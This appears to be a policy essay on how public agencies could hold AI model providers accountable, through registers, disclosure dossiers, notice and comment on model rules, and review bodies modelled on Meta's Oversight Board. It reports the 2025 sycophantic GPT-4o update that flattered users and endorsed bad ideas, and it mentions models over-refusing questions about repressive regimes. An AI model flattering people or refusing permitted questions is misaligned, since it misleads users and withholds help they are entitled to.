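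Das and Guha looked for the same system in two sources covering the same country. This is easier than matching entries across countries, which they did not attempt. From 490 candidate pairs they confirmed 81 matches, 48 of them in Norway. The Dutch national register held 1,507 records and an EU-wide collection held 168 for the Netherlands, and only nine matched. The true overlap may be larger, since names, languages and update times differ. But if two lists of one government's systems are this hard to reconcile, nobody will be able to tell from such entries that a benefits assistant in country A and another in country C share a model.

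Adding more fields to the registers would not be enough either. The American register covered 21 of the 23 fields, but agencies filled in only 55% of those 21 on average. Argentina's register covered five, all of which were filled in.

### Caputo's Model and System Dossier

Registers give each system a line or two, but a court needs much more. To provide it, the American legal scholar Nicholas Caputo proposes in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) that an agency compile a "Model and System Dossier" whenever it adopts an AI system it will rely on to make rules or decide cases.

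The dossier would describe what the system does, how much it influences the decision, and how often officials overrule it. It would cover where the data came from, how accurate the system is overall and for different groups, what happened when testers tried to break it, and how the agency monitors it for declining performance. It would also explain what anyone can reconstruct about a single decision, log every change, name the officials responsible, and list any limits the supplier places on audits or disclosure. Caputo would ask for less disclosure when the stakes are lower.

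Unlike a register entry, the dossier would have legal consequences, because it would be part of the record on which a court reviews the agency's decision. A claimant could argue that the agency had never tested the system on cases like hers. If independent auditors had confirmed that the agency met the standards, the court would presume that the technical side was reasonable, which Caputo calls "deference to audit". The claimant could still win by pointing to a specific flaw.

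If the model changed materially, the agency would have to update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effect. Caputo would treat a change as material if it altered approval rates, the factors that drive results, how different groups fare or the model's basic design.

This proposal suits the man with the disability claim well. But it reaches the provider only indirectly, and an agency can't log a change it hasn't heard about or describe training data it has never seen. Caputo suggests writing audit rights into contracts and having the agency state what the supplier withheld and why, so that a court can judge the reason. The proposal would do less for the woman in country B because her assistant doesn't decide cases. Caputo uses a website chatbot as his example of a system that needs less scrutiny than one that refuses benefits.

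### Objections to disclosure

Companies' first objection is that disclosure would give away trade secrets. Some of what they withhold does have commercial value, and Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits give companies a reason not to disclose their training data. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything and stay in business. But IBM put the model's total cost at about $10 million, so the details of how it was built are probably worth much less to a rival than those of a leading model.

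A better answer is to control who sees the secret. Caputo suggests that suppliers submit confidential material to the court and, where appropriate, to the challenger's experts, much as the CJEU required Dun & Bradstreet to show its disputed information to a court or regulator. Many of the facts an agency needs, such as error rates in its own language, are hardly secret.

Security is a stronger objection for some items. A detailed account of a safety filter helps people bypass it, and a public list of the exact model version behind every government assistant would show attackers which known exploits to try on each one. Agencies could share exact versions among themselves and publish only the names of the provider and model. Companies also overuse the security argument. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason to withhold other information, both describe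 how they protect their models from theft.

Disclosure can also produce a lot of paperwork. Caputo wants more documentation for AI but complains that record-keeping has burdened American rulemaking, where one change to an air pollution limit took three years and a 200-page explanation. AI may help with the reading. The index team had an AI agent search for information on the six companies that sent no report. It found information the human researchers had missed on about 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on about eight. Experts still had to check its findings, some of which looked relevant but weren't.

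The hardest objection is Stewart's, that disclosure alone is not accountability. Disclosure has the most effect when it goes to someone who can act on it, such as an agency that can refuse to renew a contract or a regulator that can impose fines. Disclosure to anyone else is useful mostly for the new evidence it provides.

### Finding the other two agencies

Suppose each of the three benefits agencies had recorded the exact version of its model, the date its assistant moved to that version, and an official to contact. The agency in country A has checked 1,338 answers from before the update and 1,338 from after it, too few to rule out chance as the reason for the rise in errors. It searches the records for the same version, finds the agencies in countries B and C, and asks whether they have checked their assistants' answers. If they have similar samples and similar results, the three agencies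 together have about 80 errors before the update and 120 after. A gap that large would appear by chance only about four times in a thousand.

The date is as important as the version because agencies upgrade at different times, so comparing errors by calendar month would mix the old model with the new. With the dates, each agency can compare its own errors before and after the upgrade, and the three can then combine the differences. This also accounts for one country's rules being harder than another's. Das and Guha suggest that all registers share a small core, including a system identifier and the date of the last update. Adding the provider and version to that core would make the search possible, though for security the exact version might have to be visible only to agencies.

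A notice from the provider would also have told all three agencies when to start checking, but it would not have told them about each other. The provider could fix that by asking its public-sector customers whether they would like an introduction, or by passing on an error report from one to the rest. Neither Article 53 nor the Code's transparency chapter requires the provider to do either.

None of this works unless each agency pays people to check answers, and country B has the least reason to because it has the fewest queries. An entry might persuade it to check a few hundred answers, since a small sample is more useful when others can add to it.

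The pooled result would not identify the woman who never applied. But the agency in country B would know the date its assistant got worse, and could post a notice on its website asking everyone who had used the assistant since then to check whether they qualify. The notice could reach her even if the agency had deleted her conversation.

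## Who has a say in a provider's rules, and must the provider give reasons for them?

The notice on country B's website would reach people only after the update had given some of them wrong answers. Administrative law also lets people object earlier, while an authority is still writing a rule. American federal agencies have allowed this since 1946 through notice and comment.

Suppose the agency that runs American disability benefits wants to give claimants less time to send in medical evidence. It publishes a draft rule with its reasons, the supporting evidence and a deadline for comments, often a month or two away. Anyone can comment, and a patients' charity might point out that some rural hospitals take longer than the new limit to release records. The agency must consider the comments and answer the significant ones, though it need not agree with them. It then publishes the final rule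 with its reasons. If it never addressed the charity's point, a court can set the rule aside, so officials have a strong reason to read the comments.

AI companies follow parts of this procedure when they write rules for their models, but no court checks whether they answered anyone.

### How OpenAI revises the Model Spec

Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group drawn from research, product, safety, legal and other teams approves the final text, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Dozens of employees have written parts of it. OpenAI also draws on public criticism, feedback forms and surveys when it revises the text, but outsiders do not take part in approving it.

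OpenAI came closest to holding a comment period in 2024, when it released the first version of its Model Spec. The Decoder reported that the company invited public feedback on the document's goals, rules and standards for two weeks, and that it also hoped to involve policymakers and trusted institutions from around the world. The latest version, of 29 October 2026, was already final when OpenAI announced it. It reorganises the rules around five values, including honesty and minimising harm. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the limits set by both.

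The Model Spec explains its rules well. OpenAI writes it mainly for people, so that users and policymakers can debate it, and it includes examples of good and bad answers. It explains some of its changes less fully. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the old and new texts and quotes a changelog entry that "Makes 'Control and communicate side effects' a user-level principle". Side effects are things a model does on the way to its goal, such as overwriting a record that it only needed to read. The person using the model can override a user-level principle.

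The quoted entry gives no reason for the change. A permit office that lets a model work in its records might well have objected. Mowshowitz reports an opinion from Anthropic's Claude Opus model that the change makes no practical difference, because users could already do this. That may be right, but under notice and comment the permit office could have asked about the change, and OpenAI would have had to answer.

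### How Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) wrote *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, primarily for Claude, and put precision ahead of accessibility. It gives reasons for most of its guidance because Anthropic believes that a model trained on explanations copes better with new situations than one trained on bare rules. For instance, Askell and colleagues worry that if Claude were trained always to recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional subject, even when this wouldn't help the person, it might learn a general habit of protecting itself at the person's expense.

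Here, giving reasons is a training method. It still has some value for the public. Anthropic says that publishing the constitution lets people tell intended from unintended behaviour and send useful feedback. But Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, criticise the 84-page text as inaccessible to users and the wider public. A person whose question about domestic violence and benefits went unanswered would have to search the whole text for the relevant principle.

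Anthropic asked outside experts for feedback and collected comments from earlier Claude models. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) counted fifteen outside contributors in the acknowledgements, two of them Catholic clergy. Many companies don't name their reviewers at all, but Anthropic's list does not show what each reviewer asked for or whether Anthropic agreed.

Anthropic also met privately over many months with dozens of religious scholars from several faiths, partly to learn how their traditions might inform Claude's training. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026) reports that many had to sign nondisclosure agreements covering unpublished research, and that Anthropic demanded confidentiality for key parts of many conversations. Governments also consult experts privately before they publish a draft, but without a public stage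 afterwards, outsiders can't tell which traditions had influence. An anthropologist in Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026) warns that this kind of consultation can favour some traditions and distort others.

A commentary from the University of Oxford suggests a different source of outside standards, the emerging human rights standards for AI, which matter more because Claude is used worldwide and many states are unable or unwilling to regulate it. States negotiate some of these standards, so a small country could have helped write them.

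Anthropic expects to revise the constitution and to consult experts again, but it has not committed to a procedure. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, asks for a very small one, in which Anthropic would always consult Amanda Askell, one of the lead authors, and the latest Claude Opus about changes, and would say publicly if it overrode either of them. Anthropic would then at least have any public overrides to explain, but the only parties it had to consult would be its own employee and its own product.

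### Usage policies and retirements

Companies usually announce usage policy changes and model retirements in advance, but they do not ask for comments. Anthropic, for example, published a revised usage policy in August 2025, a month before it took effect, with an explanation of the main changes.

| Step in notice and comment | Model Spec | Claude's constitution | Retiring a version |
|---|---|---|---|
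| Publish a draft | In 2024 only | No | No, only a date |
| Take comments from anyone | Feedback form and surveys | Feedback after publication | Customers can complain |
| Answer the main comments | Partly, for a 2025 survey | Reviewers named, comments not published | No |
| Publish the final rule with reasons | Reasons for rules, short notes on changes | Reasons for most rules, written for Claude | Usually a brief reason |

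The retirement of GPT-4o from ChatGPT shows that protest can partly replace a public comment period. OpenAI removed the model on the day it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers within days after users complained. When OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, it gave about two weeks' notice. It explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, though that share amounted to several hundred thousand people.

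Business customers generally get longer notice. Anthropic's 2025 policy promised them at least 60 days before it retired a public model. In the example of the three countries, an agency had to check about 3,800 answers from the new version to detect a rise in errors from 2% to 3%. One expert checking 100 answers a day would need 38 working days, which is nearly all of the 60 calendar days and leaves almost no time to fix anything.

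### Asking the public: the trials so far

Companies have also run experiments in which ordinary people help write a model's rules. The best known is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the adult population, proposed 1,127 principles for a chatbot and cast more than 38,000 votes on each other's proposals.

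The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a "public" constitution, about half of which overlapped with the one Anthropic had written. They then trained two copies of a small model, one on each document. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people rated them as equally helpful and harmless, but the public version showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. The experiment showed that public input can change a model without making it less capable. However, it had much less effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company added one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3.

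In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design democratic processes for deciding how AI should behave. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. OpenAI said at the start that the experiments would not bind its decisions, at least for the time being. The programme produced prototypes and led OpenAI to form a team to work on public input, but none of the ten processes decided any of OpenAI's rules.

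By February 2025 OpenAI was running pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. The company acknowledged in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives, although they had prompted some changes.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a fuller survey that followed in August. The survey recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States and an average of about 37 in each of the other countries. Participants had to read English, though they could explain their views in their own language. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings, but did not read the Model Spec.

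OpenAI then had one of its own models rank the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. But random guessing would have scored 50% if OpenAI counted pairs of answers, as its list of limitations implies. OpenAI also notes that the ranking model had learned from data on human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the Spec.

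Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a reasoning model turned them into proposed changes, and after an internal review OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company clarified its rules on political content but did not accept proposals to allow tailored political content and erotica. One worry in the review was that permissive rules might enable mass manipulation, which the survey's participants had not been asked to consider.

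The participants' judgments changed OpenAI's rules, and OpenAI came close to the response step of notice and comment by reporting what it had turned down. But the company chose the prompts, made the final decision and never asked the participants whether the changes matched what they meant. Participants only judged answers to prompts, so they could not comment on decisions such as how much notice to give before retiring a model version.

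Anthropic gathered views from far more people in 2026, when nearly 81,000 users of Claude's own app, from 159 countries by its count, described what they want from AI and what they fear (Anthropic, 2026). In *Societal Impacts*, the company says it uses such research to change Claude's behaviour and its tests. Any particular change would be hard to trace to these interviews, because they covered hopes and fears, not rules. They also left out people who use Claude only through a government's assistant.

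Neither company's account of its process includes a formal role for service users or host states. The largest states might not mind, because they could still have the most influence if providers tried to reflect world opinion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view". If the weights followed population, the largest states would count most and Estonia's weight would be about one part in 6,000.

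### Drafting the EU Code of Practice

The drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI came closer to notice and comment. A public consultation in the summer of 2024 drew about 430 submissions, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations then joined the drafting. Thirteen independent experts chaired four working groups. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, took written comments on each, and released the final version in July 2025.

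The participants did not have equal access. Article 56 of the AI Act lets the AI Office invite providers and national authorities to help draw up a code, while civil society, academics and others "may support the process". Providers also attended separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two campaign groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that this gave the companies a structural advantage, while other participants could mostly only submit short questions in large online meetings and vote for the ones they liked.

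Listening closely to providers made practical sense, because signing the Code is voluntary and they knew how their models were built. Despite providers' closer access, Meta refused to sign, saying the Code went beyond what the Act requires. Rights holders objected that the copyright chapter was too weak.

The treatment of discrimination matters most for public services. The first draft included large-scale discrimination among the serious risks that providers of the most capable models would have to assess. The third draft made assessing it optional. Despite protests from civil society groups and members of the European Parliament, the final Code lists only four risks that providers must always assess: chemical, biological and similar weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers must still consider whether their models pose other serious risks, including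 risks to fundamental rights.

National authorities within the EU had a role in this process, but Article 56 gives none to governments outside the EU. A Ukrainian or Albanian ministry that runs its assistant on the same models could at most have joined as one of a thousand participants.

### When reasons come afterwards: the flattering GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT without announcing it, because it expected the difference to be subtle. Users quickly noticed that the model had become sycophantic, flattering them and agreeing with bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published two explanations, on 29 April and 2 May.

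OpenAI's longer explanation of its sycophantic update is a good example of a provider giving reasons. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The update did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway, which it called the wrong decision. It promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, to let some users try new versions early, and to announce even small updates.

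Most of OpenAI's explanation would be familiar to a court reviewing a public agency, because it covered what the company knew, what it gave weight to and which warning it set aside. The Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy, so OpenAI was also admitting that it had broken its own published rule. It went beyond an apology by identifying a cause and changing the procedure for later releases.

OpenAI's explanation has clear limits as a model for accountability. The company decided for itself what to disclose, and nobody outside could demand the testers' notes or hold it to its promises. It also gave reasons only because the fault was conspicuous. Anyone can notice a chatbot that praises a terrible business plan, and ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users who could complain. The woman in country B, by contrast, received a fluent, polite and wrong answer about her income. A rise in such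 answers from 2% to 3% would cause no outcry, so nobody would ask for reasons.

The sycophantic model needed fixing too quickly for notice and comment, which would have left it in place during a two-month consultation. American law lets an agency skip this step if it has good cause, and agencies often take comments afterwards. Providers could use the same rule for urgent repairs, but it would not cover changes they plan months ahead, such as model retirements and new editions of their behaviour rules.

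### Why open participation does not cure disregard

Stewart's *Remedying Disregard in Global Regulatory Governance* (2014) explains why a comment period alone might not help the woman in country B. It distinguishes two forms of disregard. The first is a particular regulator's neglect of weaker groups in its decisions. The second is a pattern across regulation as a whole, in which regimes that serve dominant states and businesses are strong and regimes that would protect weaker groups are often weak or missing. Stewart cites the United Nations' response to the cholera epidemic in Haiti, where it denied victims compensation and did not seriously consider a standing system for compensating people its operations harm.

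The Code of Practice has detailed duties on weapons and cyberattacks but nothing specific on wrong benefit advice. This may not count as lopsided regulation in Stewart's sense, which covers only unjustified neglect. A rule-maker with limited time can defend putting biological attacks first, because one could kill a great many people. It would be harder to defend having no process anywhere for people harmed by bad advice to raise the matter with the provider.

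He also distinguishes being ignored in the procedure from being harmed by the result. A provider that consults nobody in country B might still release an update that gives people there better advice. It could also consult the country's claimants and then disregard them.

Open invitations to comment favour those with the time and resources to respond. When the Basel Committee, the network of banking regulators, began taking public comments, some community groups wrote in, but most of the responses came from academics and major industry groups. Kingsbury adds that European campaigners came to see similar provisions in a proposed EU-US trade agreement as a licence for business to lobby. A provider's comment page would probably attract software companies, researchers, well-funded campaigners and enthusiasts. A benefits office in a small country would have to find someone with the time to read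 a long draft in English.

Reserved seats are one possible answer. The Forest Stewardship Council, a private body that certifies timber, divides its members into environmental, social and economic chambers. Each chamber has a northern and a southern half with equal voting weight, so rich countries can't outvote poor ones by recruiting more members. The political scientist Klaus Dingwerth found that the standards still favoured northern interests and that some southern members lacked the resources to use their position. A provider that gave claimants' groups from host states a seat on an advisory body would therefore also have to pay for staff, translation and technical help. An independent fund would be safer than letting the company choose which groups to pay.

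A less burdensome option is to require the provider to publish the main objections to a draft rule and explain in a paragraph why it accepted or rejected each one. AI tools such as Britain's Consult can help sort thousands of comments, though they may misfile some. A duty to answer also helps weaker groups more than an open comment page does, because one well-documented objection from a small charity requires the same reply as a hundred copies of an industry letter. But the provider could give vague replies unless someone else had the power to reject them.

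Third, providers could consult host states directly. Governments know their own benefit law, have officials who can test a model, and already answer to the people affected. But a government that neglects a minority at home will not defend that minority before a provider, and Stewart warns that authoritarian states may push global bodies in directions that are not benign. Ministries could reasonably have a say on model retirement dates, test results in their language and notice periods, where their interests mostly match their citizens'. They should have much less influence over what the model may say about an election.

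For the update in the three countries, such a consultation could be quite modest. The provider would give the agencies early access to the new version, and each would test both versions on the same 1,338 benefit questions. An expert checking 100 answers a day could finish in about five weeks. By pooling their results, the three agencies could show the provider the rise in errors before the release. The provider might still release the update because it is faster and better at most tasks, but it would have to tell the agencies why.

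## What happened when companies were made to offer review of their own decisions?

If the provider told the three agencies that it was releasing the update anyway because the new version was faster, and they thought this a poor reason, the agencies could complain only to the provider. Social media companies have gone further. Meta let an outside board overrule it on individual posts, and the EU later passed a law requiring platforms to take part in outside review.

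### How Meta's Oversight Board works

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted a kind of "supreme court" for hard decisions about what people may post. AFP's *Zuckerberg* (2019) reported that in September 2019 the company, then called Facebook, finalised a charter that let its new Oversight Board overrule even him. The board began work the next year.

Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust that funds the Board. Meta picked the first four co-chairs and chose the other early members together with them. The Board has since found its own candidates, whom the trustees formally appoint. Members serve up to three three-year terms, and the trustees cannot dismiss a member for how they decide a case.

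Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can go to the Oversight Board, and Meta can also refer cases (Oversight Board, 2024). The Board chooses which cases to hear and tests Meta's decision against the company's published rules, its stated values and international human rights law. According to Chu's *The Role of Quasi-Judicial Oversight in Global Tech Platform Governance*, the human rights test rests mainly on a treaty article about free expression. A restriction on expression must follow a clear rule, serve a legitimate aim and go no further than necessary.

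Meta must carry out the Oversight Board's ruling on a post unless doing so would break the law. The Board's charter also commits Meta to apply the ruling to identical posts in the same context, where Meta considers this feasible. The Board's policy advisory opinions on wider questions are only advice, as are its recommendations about Meta's rules, though Meta must answer the recommendations publicly within 60 days.

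### The Board's record

Meta's Oversight Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024 and issued 65 decisions, or one for about every 8,600 appeals, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025). A third of the cases came from the United States and Canada and 3% from sub-Saharan Africa, which partly reflects where Meta's users live.

Of the 65 decisions, 31 were summary decisions, which the Board issues when Meta reverses its original decision after the Board selects a case. So Meta itself later judged its original decision wrong in at least 48% of the Board's decisions that year. The Board picks difficult and important cases, so this figure is weak evidence of how often Meta errs in general. But it does show that having someone look again can be enough to get a mistake corrected.

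By July 2026 the Oversight Board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. Board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026) write in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations wholly or partly. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* puts the figure at 80% of 326, but that includes recommendations whose feasibility the company is still exploring.

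Both figures are generous. In August 2025 the Board could confirm from published information that Meta had fully implemented 60 recommendations and partly implemented 47, together about a third of the 317 it had made by then. Meta had reported progress on 89 more. Meta said it had done the work for another 47, or had already been doing it, but had not published proof. It had declined 46 and left out or reworded 26.

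Some of the changes affected many people. Meta used to remove posts that applied the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely "martyr", to anyone on its list of dangerous individuals, and this caused more removals than any other word. After the Board objected, Meta narrowed the rule, and the Board's data team found that the daily number of widely viewed posts containing the word rose 19.5%. The comparison had no control group, and events in the Middle East could have caused some of the rise. Meta also tells users more often when it has removed a post because a government reported it under local law. It now does so in close to 100% of such cases, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026).

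### Trump's suspension and the 2025 rule change

Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely the day after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, then referred the case to the Oversight Board. In May the Board upheld the suspension but rejected its indefinite length because Facebook's rules did not allow for it. The Board gave the company six months to choose a proportionate penalty. Facebook settled on two years, published rules for suspending public figures during civil unrest, and let Trump back in early 2023.

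The ruling meets the test for whether a procedure works, because Facebook changed both its decision and its rule for others. But the Board heard the case because Facebook wanted it to, and Facebook controlled the evidence. The company refused to answer seven of the Board's 46 questions and answered two only in part. Some of these questions concerned whether Facebook's design choices had amplified Trump's posts.

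In January 2025 Meta rewrote its content rules without first asking its Oversight Board for an advisory opinion. It ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and stopped scanning for less severe violations. It also dropped its bans on calling gay people mentally ill and on calling women "household objects or property", according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). In April the Board ruled on particular posts, made 17 recommendations, and criticised Meta for acting hastily and outside its usual procedure. Meta only had to respond to the recommendations within 60 days.

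Meta did consult its Oversight Board about extending Community Notes, in which users add context to misleading posts, beyond the United States. In March 2026 the Board warned of risks to human rights. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reported that by September Meta was testing the notes in 16 Latin American countries as a possible replacement for professional fact-checkers. The Board urged Meta to keep the fact-checkers alongside the notes, but Meta can refuse.

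The Board can still make Meta act on a post. That same month it ordered Facebook to take down deepfakes of a Scottish councillor and a Muslim campaigner. It also made nine recommendations about the rules that had let the deepfakes stay up (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*), but these are not binding.

### Review under the EU's Digital Services Act

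The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires online platforms, except small ones, to explain their moderation decisions to users in the EU and let them appeal. A platform that removes a post or suspends an account must send the user a statement of reasons that gives the facts and the rule it relied on, discloses any use of automation, and explains how to object. The platform must also run a free internal complaints system in which software alone cannot make the decision. A user who is still dissatisfied can go to court or to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator.

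One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, opened in Ireland with start-up money from the Oversight Board's trust. In its first ten months it received nearly 10,000 disputes, of which about 3,300 were within its remit, and issued more than 1,500 decisions. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it received more than 24,000 disputes in the twelve months to March 2026, and more than half were eligible. Where its reviewers could see the content, they disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. They overturned 52% of removals and 63% of decisions to leave content up.

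Platforms often send the Centre no content, especially in disputes about accounts, and the Centre then rules for the user. RTÉ reported that these default rulings helped push the share of decisions against platforms above three-quarters in the first ten months. That share therefore reflects both how often platforms fail to cooperate and how often they are wrong.

The dispute bodies' decisions are not binding. The law requires platforms to engage with the bodies in good faith, and regulators can fine them for breaches, but a platform can still refuse to restore a post after considering a decision in the user's favour. How often this happens is unclear, because platforms do not consistently tell the Centre or the user whether they have complied. The public can find out more about whether Meta follows its voluntary board's decisions than about whether it follows those of the dispute bodies,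 which it is legally required to engage with.

### What a legal duty adds

Schramm calls what Meta and the EU both did "governance by emulation." Each imitated courts that protect individual rights, but in a setting without the state power and legal habits that make courts effective. The imitation can still have influence, because people give it some of the respect they give courts, and a company that defies it looks bad. Schramm worries about "ceremonial" compliance, in which the company changes what outsiders can see but not its internal practices. This is a more precise form of the charge that such boards only lend legitimacy, and outsiders can check it by comparing the company's practice before and after a ruling.

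Chu concludes that the EU's system is more legitimate than the Board, mainly because an outside authority certifies the EU reviewers, whereas the Board has many ties to the company it reviews. She also criticises the Board for applying human rights law inconsistently and for failing to track the effects of its work, though the second criticism is less fair now that the Board has published data on results. She thinks the EU bodies should copy the Board in publishing full reasons, taking public comments and recommending changes to general rules.

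The legal duty mostly secures access to review. Anyone in the EU with an eligible dispute can get a decision from a certified body, while the Board hears only the cases it selects. Platforms also cannot abolish the EU system, whereas the Board depends on Meta to renew its funding. In May 2026 Meta committed money to keep the Board running through 2028, but Quartz (2026), citing Engadget, reported that Meta had transferred only half of the smaller portion of the 2028 money while the two sides discussed the Board's future.

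So far, a legal duty to offer review has not made the result binding. A host state that wanted agencies to have a right of review against a provider would have to legislate for both the review and a binding result, and the Digital Services Act gives it a model only for the review.

### Moves towards a review body for AI

The Board would like to review AI companies too. It would first need changes to its governing documents, and Quartz reported that Meta had not moved forward with them. As of July 2026, no other company had publicly shown interest, according to *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (Bell, 2026). In October, the Board published an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). Meta therefore has influence over whether other companies can use the Board, even though it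 cannot change the Board's rulings.

Yoshino and Lemos say an AI company's own board would need funding the company cannot withdraw, members with fixed terms from many parts of the world, published reasons, and a clear line between binding decisions and advice. They call Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints a majority of the company's directors, a real innovation. But they object that its governing agreement is not public, that its trustees serve only one-year terms, and that shareholders can override the trust.

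*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic's founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters when the company listed its shares in November 2026. Formal powers can also fail under pressure. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned four days later after employees and investors revolted, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

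An agency with a complaint cannot appeal to a company's trust or board of directors, which supervises the company as a whole. Nor could it appeal to the outside evaluators whom Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered to admit in September 2026, because they would study safety inside the companies.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also planning a joint standards body. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that it is modelled on FINRA, the industry body that regulates American brokers. FINRA's authority comes partly from American law, which requires most brokers to join it, and a federal agency can overturn its disciplinary decisions. It also runs an arbitration service in which customers can win binding awards against brokers. Copying that service would give agencies more recourse than anything else now on offer,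 but if the AI companies copied only the standard-setting, agencies would gain no right to complain.

### What a provider's reviewable decision would be

A post has an author and a date, and a person or program decided to remove it. But in the man's disability case, the summary left out his specialist's letter because of a combination of the agency's prompt, the quality of the scans, the cloud company's settings, the model version and an official who did not check. Nobody at the provider decided anything about him, so he has to appeal against the agency's refusal.

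The agency can still find out whether the provider contributed by changing only the model version. Suppose it runs his file 20 times on each version, and the old one includes the letter 19 times and the new one 12 times. A gap that wide would appear by chance about one time in fifty, so the update probably matters. If both versions usually leave the letter out, the agency should check its prompt or scans. It would need to repeat the test on many files before blaming the provider for a pattern.

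A complaint of this kind is about a choice that affects many files. A provider's decision is reviewable in a useful sense if it meets four conditions:

1. Someone at the provider made or approved it, on a date that others can establish.
2. It changes what the model does, or who can use it.
3. The agency cannot undo the effect by changing its own prompt, data or staffing.
4. The provider could reverse, delay or soften it.

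A single wrong answer does not meet the first condition. A price rise meets all four, though a panel would have no obvious standard for judging it. The clearest cases for review are refusal categories, updates and cut-offs of service.

| Decision | What an agency would bring | What a panel could order | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a category of questions | Legitimate questions that the model refused, grouped by subject | A narrower category, or an exception for public services | The Board's opinion on "shaheed" |
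| Updating or retiring a version | Results from both versions on the same cases | Continued access to the old version during repairs | None close |
| Cutting off a customer | The provider's notice and the agency's reply | Restored access, or time to move to another supplier | The Board's account-ban cases |

Refusals are the easiest decisions to review because outsiders can detect a pattern without seeing inside the company. The Board, for example, tested ten models in 2026 and found that they refused questions about repressive regimes more than twice as often as questions about more democratic ones, according to MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta’s Oversight Board says* (2026).

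An agency has a harder job when it can't tell whose filter blocked a question, as with the one about benefits after domestic violence. A statement of reasons like the EU's would help. Each company in the chain would attach a short code to any answer it blocked, naming the rule and where to object. Microsoft's Azure service already reports which category of its content filter stopped a reply. Refusals that come from the model's training are harder to label, because no separate rule is triggered.

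A panel reviewing a model update would have to weigh gains for most customers against losses for a few. It should hesitate to withdraw a model worldwide because three agencies get one more wrong answer in every hundred. Keeping the old version available to those three would be a much smaller burden, though the provider would have to maintain it and fix security flaws. The Board normally allows itself 90 days for a case, and in the invented example the three assistants would give about 37,500 extra wrong answers in that time. A panel for providers would therefore need the power to order access to the old version while it considered the complaint.

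Cutting off an agency's access to a model most resembles suspending an account, and the Oversight Board has only just begun to review suspensions. In its first such case, in 2026, it upheld a permanent ban for threats against a journalist but raised concerns about due process in how Meta disables accounts. In December it announced another case, about an Instagram account that displayed Romanian fascist leaders (Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026)). A benefits agency would need notice, reasons and a chance to reply before it lost its model, except in an emergency such as stolen credentials. A panel could do nothing if the provider's home state had ordered the cut-off, just as Meta need not carry out a ruling that would break the law.

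Meta's charter requires the company to obey rulings on individual posts, but treats recommendations on general rules as advice. Copying that division would fail agencies because two of the three kinds of provider decision, refusal categories and updates, are general rules. A provider would have to obey the panel only when it had cut off a particular customer, and could disregard its advice on the other two, as Meta could in 2025. A useful panel would need binding power over at least the modest remedies, such as a delay or continued access to an old version. On redesigning the model, it could be limited to giving advice that the provider must answer.

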